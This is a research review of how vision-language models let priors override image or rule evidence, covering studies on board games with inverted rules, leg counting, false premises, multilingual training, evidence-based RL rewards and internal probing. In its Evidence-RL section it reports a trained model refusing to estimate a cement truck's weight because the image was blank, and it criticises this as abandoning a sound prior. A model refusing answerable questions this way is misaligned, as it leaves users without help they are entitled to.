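*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) reports the most direct test, which uses finished games of Tic-Tac-Toe, Reversi, Connect Four, and Dots and Boxes. Each question shows the final board, states a rule and asks who won or who lost. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a player with three in a row wins under the standard rule and loses under the inverse rule. The other games have similar inversions. In inverse Reversi, for example, the player with fewer pieces wins. The boards are the same under both rules, so only the stated rule changes the answer.

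The conflict here is between a rule in the prompt and a prior about what counts as winning, not strictly between an image and a prior. It also appeared when Alam replaced the pictures with boards drawn in text characters. But the model still has to let clear information override its prior.

Fourteen models averaged 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the inverse ones, where guessing would score 50%. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, got 22.2% of the inverse Reversi questions right, so it must usually have applied the standard rule. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words "KAP" and "POM", the average under the inverse rules rose to 63.1%, close to the 65.4% under the standard ones. Alam calls the tendency to keep a familiar meaning "semantic fixation".

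Alam then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model gives five answers to each question, and a program rewards those that are correct. The algorithm, GRPO, makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for its group. There were three training sets, each with 8,192 examples:

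| Training set | Games | Rules in training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | All four | Standard only | Same games, each rule |
| D2 | All four | Inverse only | Same games, each rule |
| D3 | Tic-Tac-Toe and Reversi | Both | Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, each rule |

Models trained on one rule did better than the untrained models under that rule and worse under the other. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced the larger gain on the trained rule, while reinforcement learning caused a smaller loss on the other. Training on both rules improved accuracy on the two new games under both rules. On those games, reinforcement learning did better with the standard rules, and supervised fine-tuning did better with the inverse rules.

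The likely reason is that a model can ignore the sentence stating the rule if every training prompt for a game states the same one. In D2, the usual answer was wrong in every example. A model that had learned to read the rule would have improved under both the usual and the altered rules, but these models became worse at the ordinary games, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the usual answer. In D3, the same board can have either answer, so the model has to use the stated rule. The balanced pairs in VQA v2 similarly require a model to use the image.

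The shift between training and test was tiny for D1 and D2, where only the rule changed and the games and type of board stayed the same. D3 involved a larger shift, but each new game closely resembled one in the training set. Players win both Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four by making a line, and both Reversi and Dots and Boxes by having more discs or boxes than their opponent. D3 therefore shows that what the models learned carried over to new boards with familiar kinds of rules. A game with an unfamiliar kind of rule would have been a harder test.

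### From drawn animals to realistic ones

Alam also trained the same two models to count legs in 8,192 simple computer-drawn pictures. Half showed birds with one, two or three legs, and half showed normally four-legged animals with three, four or five. Alam then tested the models on the altered animals from the benchmark by Vo and colleagues, each of which has one extra leg.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
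|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0% | 34.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

The models did improve on more realistic pictures that look very different from the training drawings, but the task was familiar. The question was the same, and the training drawings already included the anomalies used in the test, three-legged birds and five-legged animals.

The models probably weren't guessing, although guessing could also produce scores like these. If the leg counts in the drawings were equally common, a model that ignored the picture and guessed each count equally often would answer "three" for a third of the birds and "five" for a third of the other animals. It would score about 33% on the altered animals, close to the best result in the table. But it would also get most ordinary counting questions about animals wrong. The untrained models were almost perfect on the benchmark's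 "unbiased" animal questions, and training changed their scores only slightly.

The gains were smaller and less consistent on altered logos, flags and game boards. Alam concludes that the benefit does not generalise to other objects. If the model had learned to count what it sees, it should have improved at counting stripes and stars as well as legs.

Changing the question and picture helped the larger model almost as much as the training did. When Alam turned the pictures upside down and told the model to report the legs as "ITEMs", the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 20.5% on the altered animals, while the smaller model scored only 1.5%. At least for the larger model, much of the gain from training may come from weakening the association between the animal and its usual number of legs, rather than from better counting.

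### From false objects to false premises

A question can suggest a false answer by assuming that something is in the picture. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tested this with HalluScope, a benchmark made from COCO photographs. Each photograph comes with four questions. Three ask whether an object is visible: an object that is there, an unrelated object that isn't, and an object that is typical of the scene but absent. The fourth assumes that the typical object is there and asks about a detail of it, such as the logo on a batter's cap when the batter isn't wearing a cap. A good answer is that there is no cap.

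The team's method, HalluVL-DPO, uses ordinary DPO on 20,000 examples with computer-generated images. The examples include questions with true and false premises, yes/no questions about objects, and requests for descriptions. The team compared it with two methods from earlier sections, SENTINEL and OPA-DPO, whose developers focused on reducing hallucinations in the model's own answers. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column shows the share of captions that contain a false object.

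| Training | Rejects the false premise | Denies a typical but absent object | Confirms an object that is present | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 58.5% | 94.9% | 53.0% |
| SENTINEL | 4.8% | 65.4% | 92.1% | 9.0% |
| OPA-DPO | 15.9% | 77.2% | 85.6% | 10.2% |
| HalluVL-DPO | 83.5% | 76.5% | 87.4% | 12.0% |

SENTINEL is the clearest case of a gain that didn't carry over. It removed false objects from most captions, but the model still accepted about 95% of the false premises in questions. Both tests used ordinary photographs and differed only in the form of the question. A model that had learned to check the image before mentioning an object should have improved on both.

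HalluVL-DPO did far better on false premises, but its training included many questions of this form. HalluScope therefore tests whether the improvement carries over from generated images to photographs. Results from the two other models that the team trained give reason to doubt that it extends much further. After training, Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 80.4% of the false premises, up from 58.0%, but its accuracy in denying that typical but absent objects were present fell from 85.3% to 83.3%. It learned to challenge a question's premise but did not get better at noticing that an object was missing, though its accuracy on this simpler task was already high.

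A model could also learn to reject premises indiscriminately. CP-Bench, a benchmark from another team, tests for this with 750 questions that have true premises and 750 that have false ones. After training, Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 63.4% of the false premises, up from 19.2%, and accepted 75.3% of the true ones, down from 88.0%. If training had simply added a constant to the log-odds of rejecting any premise, the same rise in rejected false premises would have come with a drop in accepted true ones to roughly 50%. The model therefore learned to distinguish true premises from false ones better, though it also rejected more true ones. But the training data for HalluVL-DPO was modelled on that other team's method, so this test too was close to the training.

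The gains were small or absent on tests less like the training data. For the yes/no test HallusionBench, the team added up three accuracy measures, for a maximum of 300. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 151.2 to 152.8 and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 81.4 to 82.0. On the perception part of MME, a broad test, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 1,493 to 1,360 out of 2,000, while Qwen2-VL-7B lost only about 5 points.

Khayatan and colleagues also removed one type of training pair at a time while keeping the total at 20,000 examples. Removing a type mostly hurt performance on benchmarks with questions like those removed. But performance fell on every benchmark when they removed pairs in which both answers name an object that is present but the rejected one gets a detail wrong, such as the colour of some lights. A model can't learn to favour the better answer in such a pair by naming fewer objects or by saying "no" more often,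 which may be why these pairs were more widely useful.

The team also used data generated by Qwen2-VL-7B to train the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which then rejected 72.5% of the false premises, up from 64.4%. This shows that developers can reuse the data for another model, but not that the gains carry over to other kinds of questions, since the questions were the same kind.

In *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization*, Xu (2026) also addresses a distribution shift, but this shift is between two stages of training, not between the training data and unfamiliar test cases. A large model first learns from ordinary questions about images, then from preference pairs about harder ones, including questions with false premises and unclear spatial relations. Three AI judges compared its answers with the original model's in about 839 cases, and the trained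 model won 6.2 to 8.2 percentage points more of the comparisons than the original did. Xu does not report separate results for cases unlike the training data, so we can't tell whether the gains carry over to new kinds of cases or depend on similarity to the training data. The training also deliberately favoured longer and richer answers, so the judges may have rewarded detail.

### Other languages

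A model that answers well in English may do much worse when the same question about the same picture is in Hindi. *VEPO* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the better English performance to train LLaVA-1.5-7B in Chinese, French and Hindi. The method gives the model a question in English and finds the 20% of image patches that receive the most attention. It then blacks out those patches to make the corrupted image for a comparison like mDPO's, in which the question is in the other language.

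The team translated POPE, the yes/no test about objects, into the three languages and measured performance by F1, calculated from the "yes" answers. F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.766 in Chinese, from 0.742 to 0.794 in French and from 0.302 to 0.644 in Hindi.

Much of the large Hindi gain could come from the model saying "yes" more often, since an F1 as low as 0.302 usually means that a model says "no" to most questions. A model that always says "yes" would confirm every present object and be right half the time, which gives an F1 of 0.667, and the trained model still scores below this.

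Fu and colleagues trained the model on every language they tested, so their results can't show whether the improvement extends to new languages. They could have checked this by training only on Chinese and French and then testing on Hindi. The evidence of some transfer between tasks is better, because the model's scores on the perception part of MME rose in all three languages, with gains in recognising colours, positions and text. But the training data consisted of varied questions about images, so these tasks may not have been new to the model.

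The location of the corruption mattered too. In Chinese, blacking out random patches instead of the relevant part of the picture raised F1 to only 0.745, about 40% of the full gain.

The model improved more on Hindi when the training data mixed Hindi and English pairs. With Hindi pairs alone, average F1 on the COCO part of the test rose from 0.338 to 0.406, and the model sometimes began answering "no" too readily. With equal amounts of Hindi and English, F1 reached 0.654. When the team first taught the model to follow instructions in Hindi, adding Hindi pairs lowered F1 from 0.709 to 0.700, while adding the mixture raised it to 0.769. The English pairs may have kept the model from overfitting to a small set of Hindi questions.

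### Rewarding answers that depend on the right region

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct answer in the same way whether the model read it from the picture or guessed it from the question. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a reward that tries to tell these apart. The model gives several answers to a question, and a program scores each one in three steps:

1. It neutralises the region that probably contains the evidence, by replacing the region's image tokens with the average of the neighbouring ones. It then measures how far the answer's log-probability falls.
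2. It does the same for other regions of similar size.
3. It compares the two results to produce a margin, *m*, between −1 and 1. The margin is positive if the answer depends more on the evidence region than on the others.

The reward combines the margin with a score for correctness:

reward = correctness × ½ × [1 + tanh(*m* / 0.2)] + 0.1 × *m*

The tanh function keeps the bracketed expression between 0 and 2. If the correctness score is 1, an answer that depends clearly on the evidence region of the picture (*m* = 0.5) receives 1.04. An answer that depends equally on all regions (*m* = 0) receives 0.50, and one that depends more on the other regions (*m* = −0.5) receives about −0.04. A completely wrong answer can't receive more than 0.1. The model therefore receives the most when its answer is correct and depends on the evidence region.

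The program chooses the evidence regions from existing object labels for COCO photographs. Nobody marks which object matters for each question, so some regions are wrong. When the team substituted a random object's box, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015, which suggests that the chosen boxes are usually good enough.

The most relevant of the nine test benchmarks is FREAK, which includes objects that contradict a common prior, such as a rolling pin with one handle or a rickshaw with three tyres. None of its images were in the training data, and many of its anomalies are very different from what ordinary COCO photographs show.

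| Model | FREAK, before training | FREAK, after Evidence-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.1% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 23.1% |

This is the best evidence so far that training on ordinary photographs can help with unfamiliar conflicts. The gain on Qwen3.5-9B was stable over three training runs. None of the four models lost accuracy on any of the other benchmarks, which cover subjects such as spatial reasoning, mathematics and science. However, the models answered at least two thirds of the FREAK questions incorrectly, and the model with the best score before training gained only 2.3 points.

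It is less clear that the evidence reward caused the improvement. The team trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B on the same data but rewarded only correctness. That copy's FREAK score rose from 10.0% to 18.7%, two thirds of the full method's gain. SophiaVL-R1, an earlier method that also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 24.2% by grading the model's written reasoning without testing whether it depended on the image. The comparison is loose because SophiaVL-R1 used different training data, but ordinary reinforcement learning can evidently produce much of this improvement.

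The copy trained with the evidence reward averaged 73.8% across all nine benchmarks, compared with 61.2% for the copy trained with only the correctness reward. But a large part of that difference comes from one benchmark, MMMU, where the correctness-only copy scored 36.0%, down from the original model's 66.2%. A drop this large suggests that something else went wrong in its training, perhaps in how it wrote its answers, so the overall difference probably exaggerates the value of the evidence reward.

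The training also taught the model to require visual evidence for questions it could answer without any. Some science questions in the tests come with a blank image, and one asks whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons. The trained model replied that it couldn't tell from the image. The team presents this as the intended behaviour, but a blank image is no reason to abandon a good prior about how much trucks weigh. The problem didn't extend to questions without an image, since average accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks fell by only 0.27 points.

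### A similar idea in medicine

Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, tested how well training with a similar goal carried over to new medical questions. The study used Qwen2.5-VL-3B and PMC-VQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about medical images. Wang asked the model each of 2,000 test questions with the correct image, with no image and with an image from another question. Wang counts a visual benefit when the model is right with the correct image and wrong with the one from another question.

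Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 questions from the same collection raised accuracy from 51.7% to 52.8%, which could be due to chance. But the model's use of images changed a great deal. It gained a visual benefit on 155 questions and lost it on 203. In some of the losses, it still answered correctly but now also did so with the wrong image, while in others it no longer answered correctly. Ordinary GRPO, applied next, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

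Wang then added an evidence objective to GRPO. For questions that the model had answered correctly only with the right image, the objective trained it to score the correct answer higher with that image than with no image or a different one. On training questions, this gap grew by 0.43 after 2,000 prompts. On 188 validation questions, the gap differed from that of ordinary GRPO with equal training by −0.018 after 500 prompts, −0.001 after 1,000 and +0.013 after 2,000. Accuracy and visual benefit did not improve consistently either.

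The validation questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the objective had no clear effect even on very similar cases. This was one run of a small model with a lightly weighted objective, and a stronger version might have done better. Model size probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Evidence-RL more than doubled the FREAK score of the same 3B model. The two studies also used different measures. Evidence-RL mainly reports gains in accuracy, whereas Wang checked whether each answer depended on having the right image.

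Measuring such an objective can also go wrong. An earlier version in Wang's study scored the letter of each option as a separate token, but the model wrote the letter and the symbol before it as a single token. With the correct image, the option with the highest score differed from the model's written answer on 60.4% of questions. An apparent improvement in the use of evidence disappeared when Wang scored the tokens that the model produced.

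### A deployed model and missing images

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported in *Introducing GPT-5* that it had tested models on CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, with all the images removed. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. If those tasks included questions with missing images, the test closely resembled the training.

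GPT-5 also confidently described missing images in the *Mirage* study by Asadi and colleagues, so its improvement on missing charts did not prevent the same failure elsewhere. That study's average of more than 60% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 9%, because it covers models from several companies and comes from different questions and prompts. OpenAI also changed much else between o3 and GPT-5, so comparing those two models can't show how much of the difference came from the training on impossible tasks.

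### Where gains carried over

The studies differ in how far they moved from the training data and in whether they could detect transfer:

| Training | How the test differed | Result | Can it separate transfer from similarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games, one rule | Opposite rule | Worse than before training | Yes |
| Board games, both rules | New games with related rules | Better | Partly, because the rules were related |
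| Leg counting | Realistic animals, same question | Better | Only for the look of the pictures |
| Leg counting | Other altered objects | Little gain | Yes |
| SENTINEL | Questions with false premises | No gain | Yes |
| HalluVL-DPO | Photographs, same forms of question | Much better | Only for the look of the pictures |
| Xu's two-stage training | No separate unfamiliar cases | Slightly better overall | No |
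| VEPO | Same languages as in training | Better | Not between languages |
| Evidence-RL | Unusual objects and other benchmarks | Better | Partly, because rewarding correctness alone also helped |
| Wang's evidence objective | New questions from the same collection | No consistent gain | Yes, but only for similar questions |
| GPT-5 | Charts removed from questions | Much better than o3 | No |

Gains carried over better to new styles of picture than to new kinds of question. Models trained to count legs in drawings also improved at counting legs on realistic animals, but improved little at counting stripes. HalluVL-DPO's training on false premises about generated images also helped with false premises about photographs, while SENTINEL's training on describing photographs did not. This pattern suggests that the training often changes how a model handles a particular kind of question without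 much changing how it uses images for other kinds.

Varied training data helped when it made a shortcut fail. Alam's three training sets were the same size, so the harm from training on one rule wasn't due to a lack of examples. Adding the opposite rule meant that the model had to use the stated rule to answer correctly. Similarly, drawings of birds with one, two and three legs penalise a model that always answers "three", while a larger set of only three-legged birds would not, however many species it included. To teach a model to use the evidence, the training data must include both cases where the usual answer is right and cases where it is wrong.

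Even this kind of variety has been shown to help only with fairly similar tasks. Evidence-RL is the main exception, because its gains extended to unusual objects and several other kinds of question. But rewarding correct answers alone produced much of its gain on those objects, and Wang found no consistent benefit from a related objective. Evidence-RL's results make it plausible that at least some models learn a broader habit of using images, but they don't establish that rewarding dependence on the image produces that habit.

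## Is the evidence unseen, or seen and overruled?

A model that answers "2" for the three-legged peacock may have missed the third leg, or it may have detected the leg and given the usual answer anyway. The potential benefit of training against priors depends on which happened. If information about the third leg reaches the layers that produce the answer, training only has to give it more weight relative to the prior. If the information never gets there, the evidence term in the model's log-odds stays close to zero whatever the evidence weight. Even a model that weighed evidence perfectly would then answer "2", and only better vision would help.

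The vision encoders that Vo and colleagues tested passed on enough information to count legs, but the language model may still be unable to use it.

### Errors that worked examples can correct

Wang and colleagues, who used the example of the three-legged peacock, looked for errors that a model can avoid without additional training. Before the question, they put worked examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. One example showed a five-legged dog with the answer "5". Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so if they correct an error, the model probably already had the ability it needed.

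The test used 1,160 pictures and five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. In 510 of the pictures, the researchers used an image generator to change the property the task asked about. They passed the ordinary pictures through the same generator so that the two kinds would not differ in style. The examples covered the possible answers about equally often and mixed ordinary and altered pictures, so a model could not improve by learning which answer was most common.

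Sixteen examples changed the accuracy of two large Qwen3-VL models by this many percentage points:

| Model and task | Altered pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, all tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| 32B, counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| 235B, all tasks | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| 235B, counting legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |

If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. Models of about 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved, by 11.5 to 30.3 points on both kinds combined.

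The smaller Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered pictures. They also did about as well when the answers in the examples were shuffled, so they were hardly using the content of the examples. A large model may overrule evidence that a small one can't use at all, which matters because most experiments on preference training have used models of about this size.

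The examples may have lowered accuracy on ordinary animals by leading the models to count legs, perhaps unreliably, instead of recalling the usual number. Or they may have taught the models to distrust the usual number. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, and two other results support it. The examples helped less with altered animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. The team also tested 450 pictures, each showing 8 to 16 simple shapes, for which there is no usual number. The examples did not reliably help with these, and accuracy fell for some counts, such as 10 and 15. A few worked examples can help a model use an ability that a prior suppresses, but they don't give it an ability it lacks.

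The results for the direction of objects are harder to interpret. All the altered pictures in this task showed objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones did. The examples may simply have made the models more willing to answer "up" or "down".

A second experiment hid part of the image from the model. The team used LatentLens, a method that finds words matching the content of each image token. In the peacock picture, some tokens match "peacock" and others match "leg". The researchers blocked the "peacock" tokens while the model produced its answer. The prompt contained no worked examples. As a control, they blocked the same number of random tokens.

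Blocking the image tokens that suggested the usual answer raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B by 14.2 percentage points on counting, 15.0 on colours and 6.2 on shapes. Gemma-4 31B gained 17.9, 9.2 and 3.2 points. On all five tasks, this worked better than blocking random tokens in both models. Blocking tokens adds no information, so the models must already have had evidence that they were not using. Still, Gemma-4's accuracy on counting rose only from 40.9% to 58.8%, which leaves many errors that a prior for the usual answer may not explain.

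### Clarity and the strength of the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell studied how the balance between image and prior changes in eleven open models with eight different designs. In one item, the image shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. The model has to complete a statement about what sits there, and its prior favours "parrot".

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the log-odds between them, and Vankadaru and DuTell call this difference the *margin*. Here it is the logit for the first token of "eagle" minus the logit for the first token of "parrot". A positive margin means the model favours the answer the image supports.

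With clear pictures from a collection called WHOOPS, the models favoured the image's answer on 64% to 82% of the conflict items. The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this formula to the results:

log-odds that the model favours the image's answer = *a* × log(clarity) − *b* × prior strength + *c*

Clarity is 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the blur radius in pixels, so an untouched picture has a clarity of 1. Prior strength is the margin by which the model favours the prior's answer when it receives no image.

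For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *a* is 0.31 and *b* is 0.22. A blur with a radius of 8 pixels lowers log(clarity) by 4.17 and therefore the log-odds by 1.29. If the model favours the image's answer for 73% of clear pictures, the formula predicts 43% for blurred ones. Strengthening the prior by 2 instead would lower the 73% to about 64%.

Both weights were clearly above zero on ten of the eleven models. On the other, Gemma-3-12B, the weight for the prior was positive but too uncertain to rule out zero. The two effects added up in log-odds, as they should under Bayes' rule. On seven models for which the researchers could control the blur precisely, the strongest blur lowered the share of image-supported answers by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong.

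But clarity and prior strength together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer a model favoured. The formula describes two general tendencies but poorly predicts which answer a model will favour for any single picture. One reason may be that the amount of blur is a crude measure of evidence, since the same blur can make a small eagle unrecognisable but leave a large one easy to identify.

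The effect of clarity is also easy to measure incorrectly. Three of the models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels before processing it, which removes most of the blur from a larger picture. For these models, *a* was close to zero when the researchers blurred the full-size pictures, but between 0.31 and 0.33 when they blurred the pictures after shrinking them. A researcher who blurred only the full-size pictures would have concluded that clarity has no effect on these models.

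Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three much newer models on WHOOPS. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the image's answer on 90% of the conflict items, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 92% and Gemini 4 Argon on 95%. With the strongest blur, these figures fell to 76%, 84% and 91%. The percentages exclude the roughly one in ten replies that matched neither the image nor the prior. Leading models of late 2026 therefore still answer from a prior on some clear pictures, though much less often than the open models. Such errors are now too few for some tests. When the researchers tested whether cropping the pictures would correct them, they had only two to four errors per model to work with.

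### Following the evidence through the network

If a model has missed the eagle, changing the eagle should barely affect its margin. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred, greyed or added noise to the object that contradicted the prior, then did the same to the rest of the picture. On ten of the eleven models, all three changes lowered the margin more when applied to the object than to the rest of the picture. Blurring only the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91, while greying an area of the same size elsewhere lowered it by at most 0.13. This means the models were, at least on average, responding to the object itself.

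Making the object easier to see helped much less. Sharpening it or raising its contrast changed the share of image-supported answers by −4.5 to +0.8 points across nine models. Cropping the picture to the object corrected 13% to 29% of the prior-driven answers, but 7% to 19% of the answers that had followed the image no longer did. Because the models had followed the image far more often than their priors, eight of the nine did worse overall after cropping.

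When the whole picture was very blurred, restoring only the object's clear pixels raised the share of image-supported answers by 10 to 35 points. Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that in a clear picture, the object's evidence already reaches the answer, so a correction must act inside the model. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't prove it for every error. If an encoder can't recognise an unusual object, sharpening its outline may not help.

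To trace the evidence, the researchers ran each model on the original picture but replaced its internal activity in some layers with the activity from a run on a greyscale copy. If this lowered the margin as much as showing the model the greyscale copy did, the evidence must have been passing through the part they replaced. In the early layers, the evidence was at the image tokens. Between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model, it moved to the position where the model produces its answer.

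The evidence took much the same route when the picture agreed with the prior. The researchers also found no clear difference in depth between conflicts in which the model favoured the image and those in which it favoured the prior. Conflicts don't seem to have a separate mechanism that training could adjust on its own, so changing this route would probably also affect how the model processes ordinary pictures. But the researchers could trace the evidence only when turning the picture grey moved the margin by at least 0.5. The image clearly had some influence in those cases, so the result can't show how often a model misses the evidence completely.

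The next experiment tested *attention heads*, components that copy information from some tokens to others. In each model, the researchers chose the 20 heads that pushed the answer most strongly towards what the image showed. When they replaced these heads' outputs with their averages, ten of the eleven models lost 4% to 25% of their image-supported answers. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers removed at most 6.5% of those answers.

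Amplifying the heads had the opposite effect. The researchers tripled the distance between each head's output and its average, which corrected 12% to 21% of the prior-driven answers on new WHOOPS pictures in eight models and 33% in the ninth, Emu3. In many of these cases, the evidence must already have been inside the model, because amplifying a signal doesn't add information about the picture. But some of the corrections may be a side effect of disturbing the network, since amplifying random heads worked just as well in one model.

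The heads also transferred poorly to another dataset. On ViLP, Luo and colleagues' benchmark of unusual pictures, amplifying these heads worked better than amplifying random ones on only five of the nine models. It also made the models stop following the image in 3% to 12% of the cases where they had followed it before. Training could have the same problem, because increasing the influence of a few components can correct one collection of conflicts and do harm on another.

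The experiment leaves at least two thirds of the prior-driven answers unexplained. In some, the model may have missed the object. In others, evidence that reached the answer by a different route may have been too weak to outweigh the prior. The 12% to 33% range is therefore not an estimate of how often models overrule evidence they have detected.

### When a text contradicts the image

Barua and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence separately from the weight that a model gives it. They used conflicts between a picture and a written passage. For example, the picture shows a blue sky and the passage describes it as overcast and grey. They recorded each model's log-odds between "grey" and "blue" four times: with the question alone, with the passage added, with the picture added, and with both added. The question alone gives the prior. The shift from that prior when the model receives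 only the passage is the text evidence, and the shift when it receives only the picture is the image evidence. They then fitted two weights:

log-odds with both = prior + β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence

The team damaged the evidence in 36 combinations by blurring the pictures and replacing random words in the passages. They fitted the weights to cases where at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict the cases where both were. Across four small models, the predictions accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in the log-odds.

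That is a much better fit than the 3% to 10% in the study by Vankadaru and DuTell. One likely reason is that Barua and colleagues measured how far each picture moved the model, whereas clarity and prior strength leave out how convincing the object is. But the figures are not directly comparable, because one is for predicting the log-odds and the other is for predicting which answer came out ahead.

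A rule by which the model follows only the source that makes it more confident had an R² 0.22 to 0.35 lower, so the models seem to combine the two sources instead of choosing one. The old weights also predicted the results almost as well as newly fitted ones when pixels were blacked out and the passages were made vaguer instead.

This rule offers a new explanation for what Ailin Deng and colleagues had called a "blind faith in text", the tendency of vision-language models to believe a passage that contradicts the picture. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, favoured the text on a set of real-world scenes, even though it gave images the larger weight. With undamaged pictures and passages, its averages were as follows, with positive numbers favouring the text's answer:

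| Source | Evidence | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | +4.77 | 0.477 | +2.27 |
| Picture | −1.65 | 0.707 | −1.17 |
| Prior | | | −0.10 |
| Total | | | +1.00 |

Log-odds of +1.00 mean a probability of 73% for the text's answer. The model favored that answer because the passage's evidence was almost three times as strong as the picture's. This isn't surprising, since the passage states its answer and the model has to work out the other answer from the picture. A developer who mistook this for distrust of images might train the model to give images even more weight, when it needed clearer evidence from the picture.

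β_V differs from the evidence weight *w*. It measures whether an image counts for as much alongside a text as it does alone, so it can't detect a fault that is the same in both cases. For the half-weight model from the banana example, the clear photograph shifts the log-odds by 1.96 instead of 3.91, and Barua and colleagues would record 1.96 as the image evidence. If the photograph still shifted the log-odds by 1.96 when a passage was present, β_V would be 1, even though *w* is 0.5.

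Applying the rule to three-legged peacocks would also require testing the prior further. The prior's fitted weight was close to 1 for three of the models but only 0.53 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B. Barua and colleagues did not vary the prior independently of the evidence, and they leave conflicts between evidence and a model's own knowledge to future work.

### Evidence that the model supplies itself

A model might also behave as if it had seen something that isn't in the picture. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens, and that it needs a different remedy from the one for answering from the text alone.

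They built on Asadi and colleagues' finding that models confidently describe missing images, and asked whether something similar happens when there is an image. They gave two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, the same questions with and without the image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its answer with the image a "mirage". If its response without the image was that it couldn't answer, they labelled its answer with the image genuine. They then reworded questions slightly until they had pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels.

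Next, they trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict the label from the model's internal activity when it was given the image. Probes on the main stream of activity running through the layers were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes did better in each case, but sometimes by only one or two percentage points.

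Probes that used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image did much better, with 96% and 97% accuracy on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. But these probes had a much easier task, because the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

The team found no sign of the label in the vision encoder or the layers that convert its output into image tokens. This doesn't settle whether the encoder had detected the relevant detail, so it doesn't show that the fault arises later, in the language model. Both questions in a pair come with the same picture, and in the usual design the encoder processes the picture without the question. Its activity would then be identical for both questions, and no probe could tell them apart.

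Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. With "textual biases", the model answers from the question and general knowledge. With "spurious images", it forms an internal representation of something the picture doesn't show and answers from that. Removing clues from training questions could reduce the first kind, but reducing the second would require changing the model's internal representations.

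Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. They measured how much the text of a question raised the log-probability of the correct answer in Ovis2.5-2B, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". This measure, which they call the Prior Harnessing Index, averaged +1.20 on MMMU-Pro, +0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The questions in VQA-RAD gave the model little help with the answer, yet it still produced mirages, and the probes detected them best on this benchmark. The researchers take this as a sign of spurious images, but they describe the two kinds as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and the labels are rough. A model can also guess the same wrong answer twice without imagining a picture, so confident errors on VQA-RAD don't require spurious images.

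If such representations exist, raising the evidence weight could make these answers worse, because the model would give more weight to visual content it had made up.

### Testing what a training run changed

Vankadaru and DuTell came close to a direct test by fitting their formula to two models at several stages of training. InternVL3.5-8B went through instruction tuning and then MPO, a form of preference training. MiMo-VL-7B went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

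| Model and stage | Favours the image's answer | *a*, clarity | *b*, prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, pretrained | 76.0% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| After instruction tuning | 73.9% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| After preference training | 74.6% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Final version | 75.2% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 0.25 | 0.38 |

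Vankadaru and DuTell had predicted that the weights would shift steadily from one post-training stage to the next, but neither weight changed detectably. After preference training, *a* rose from 0.13 to 0.17 and *b* fell from 0.19 to 0.17. Both were hoped-for changes, but they were smaller than their margins of error. The margin for *a* was about ±0.07, so the test could have missed a fairly large improvement.

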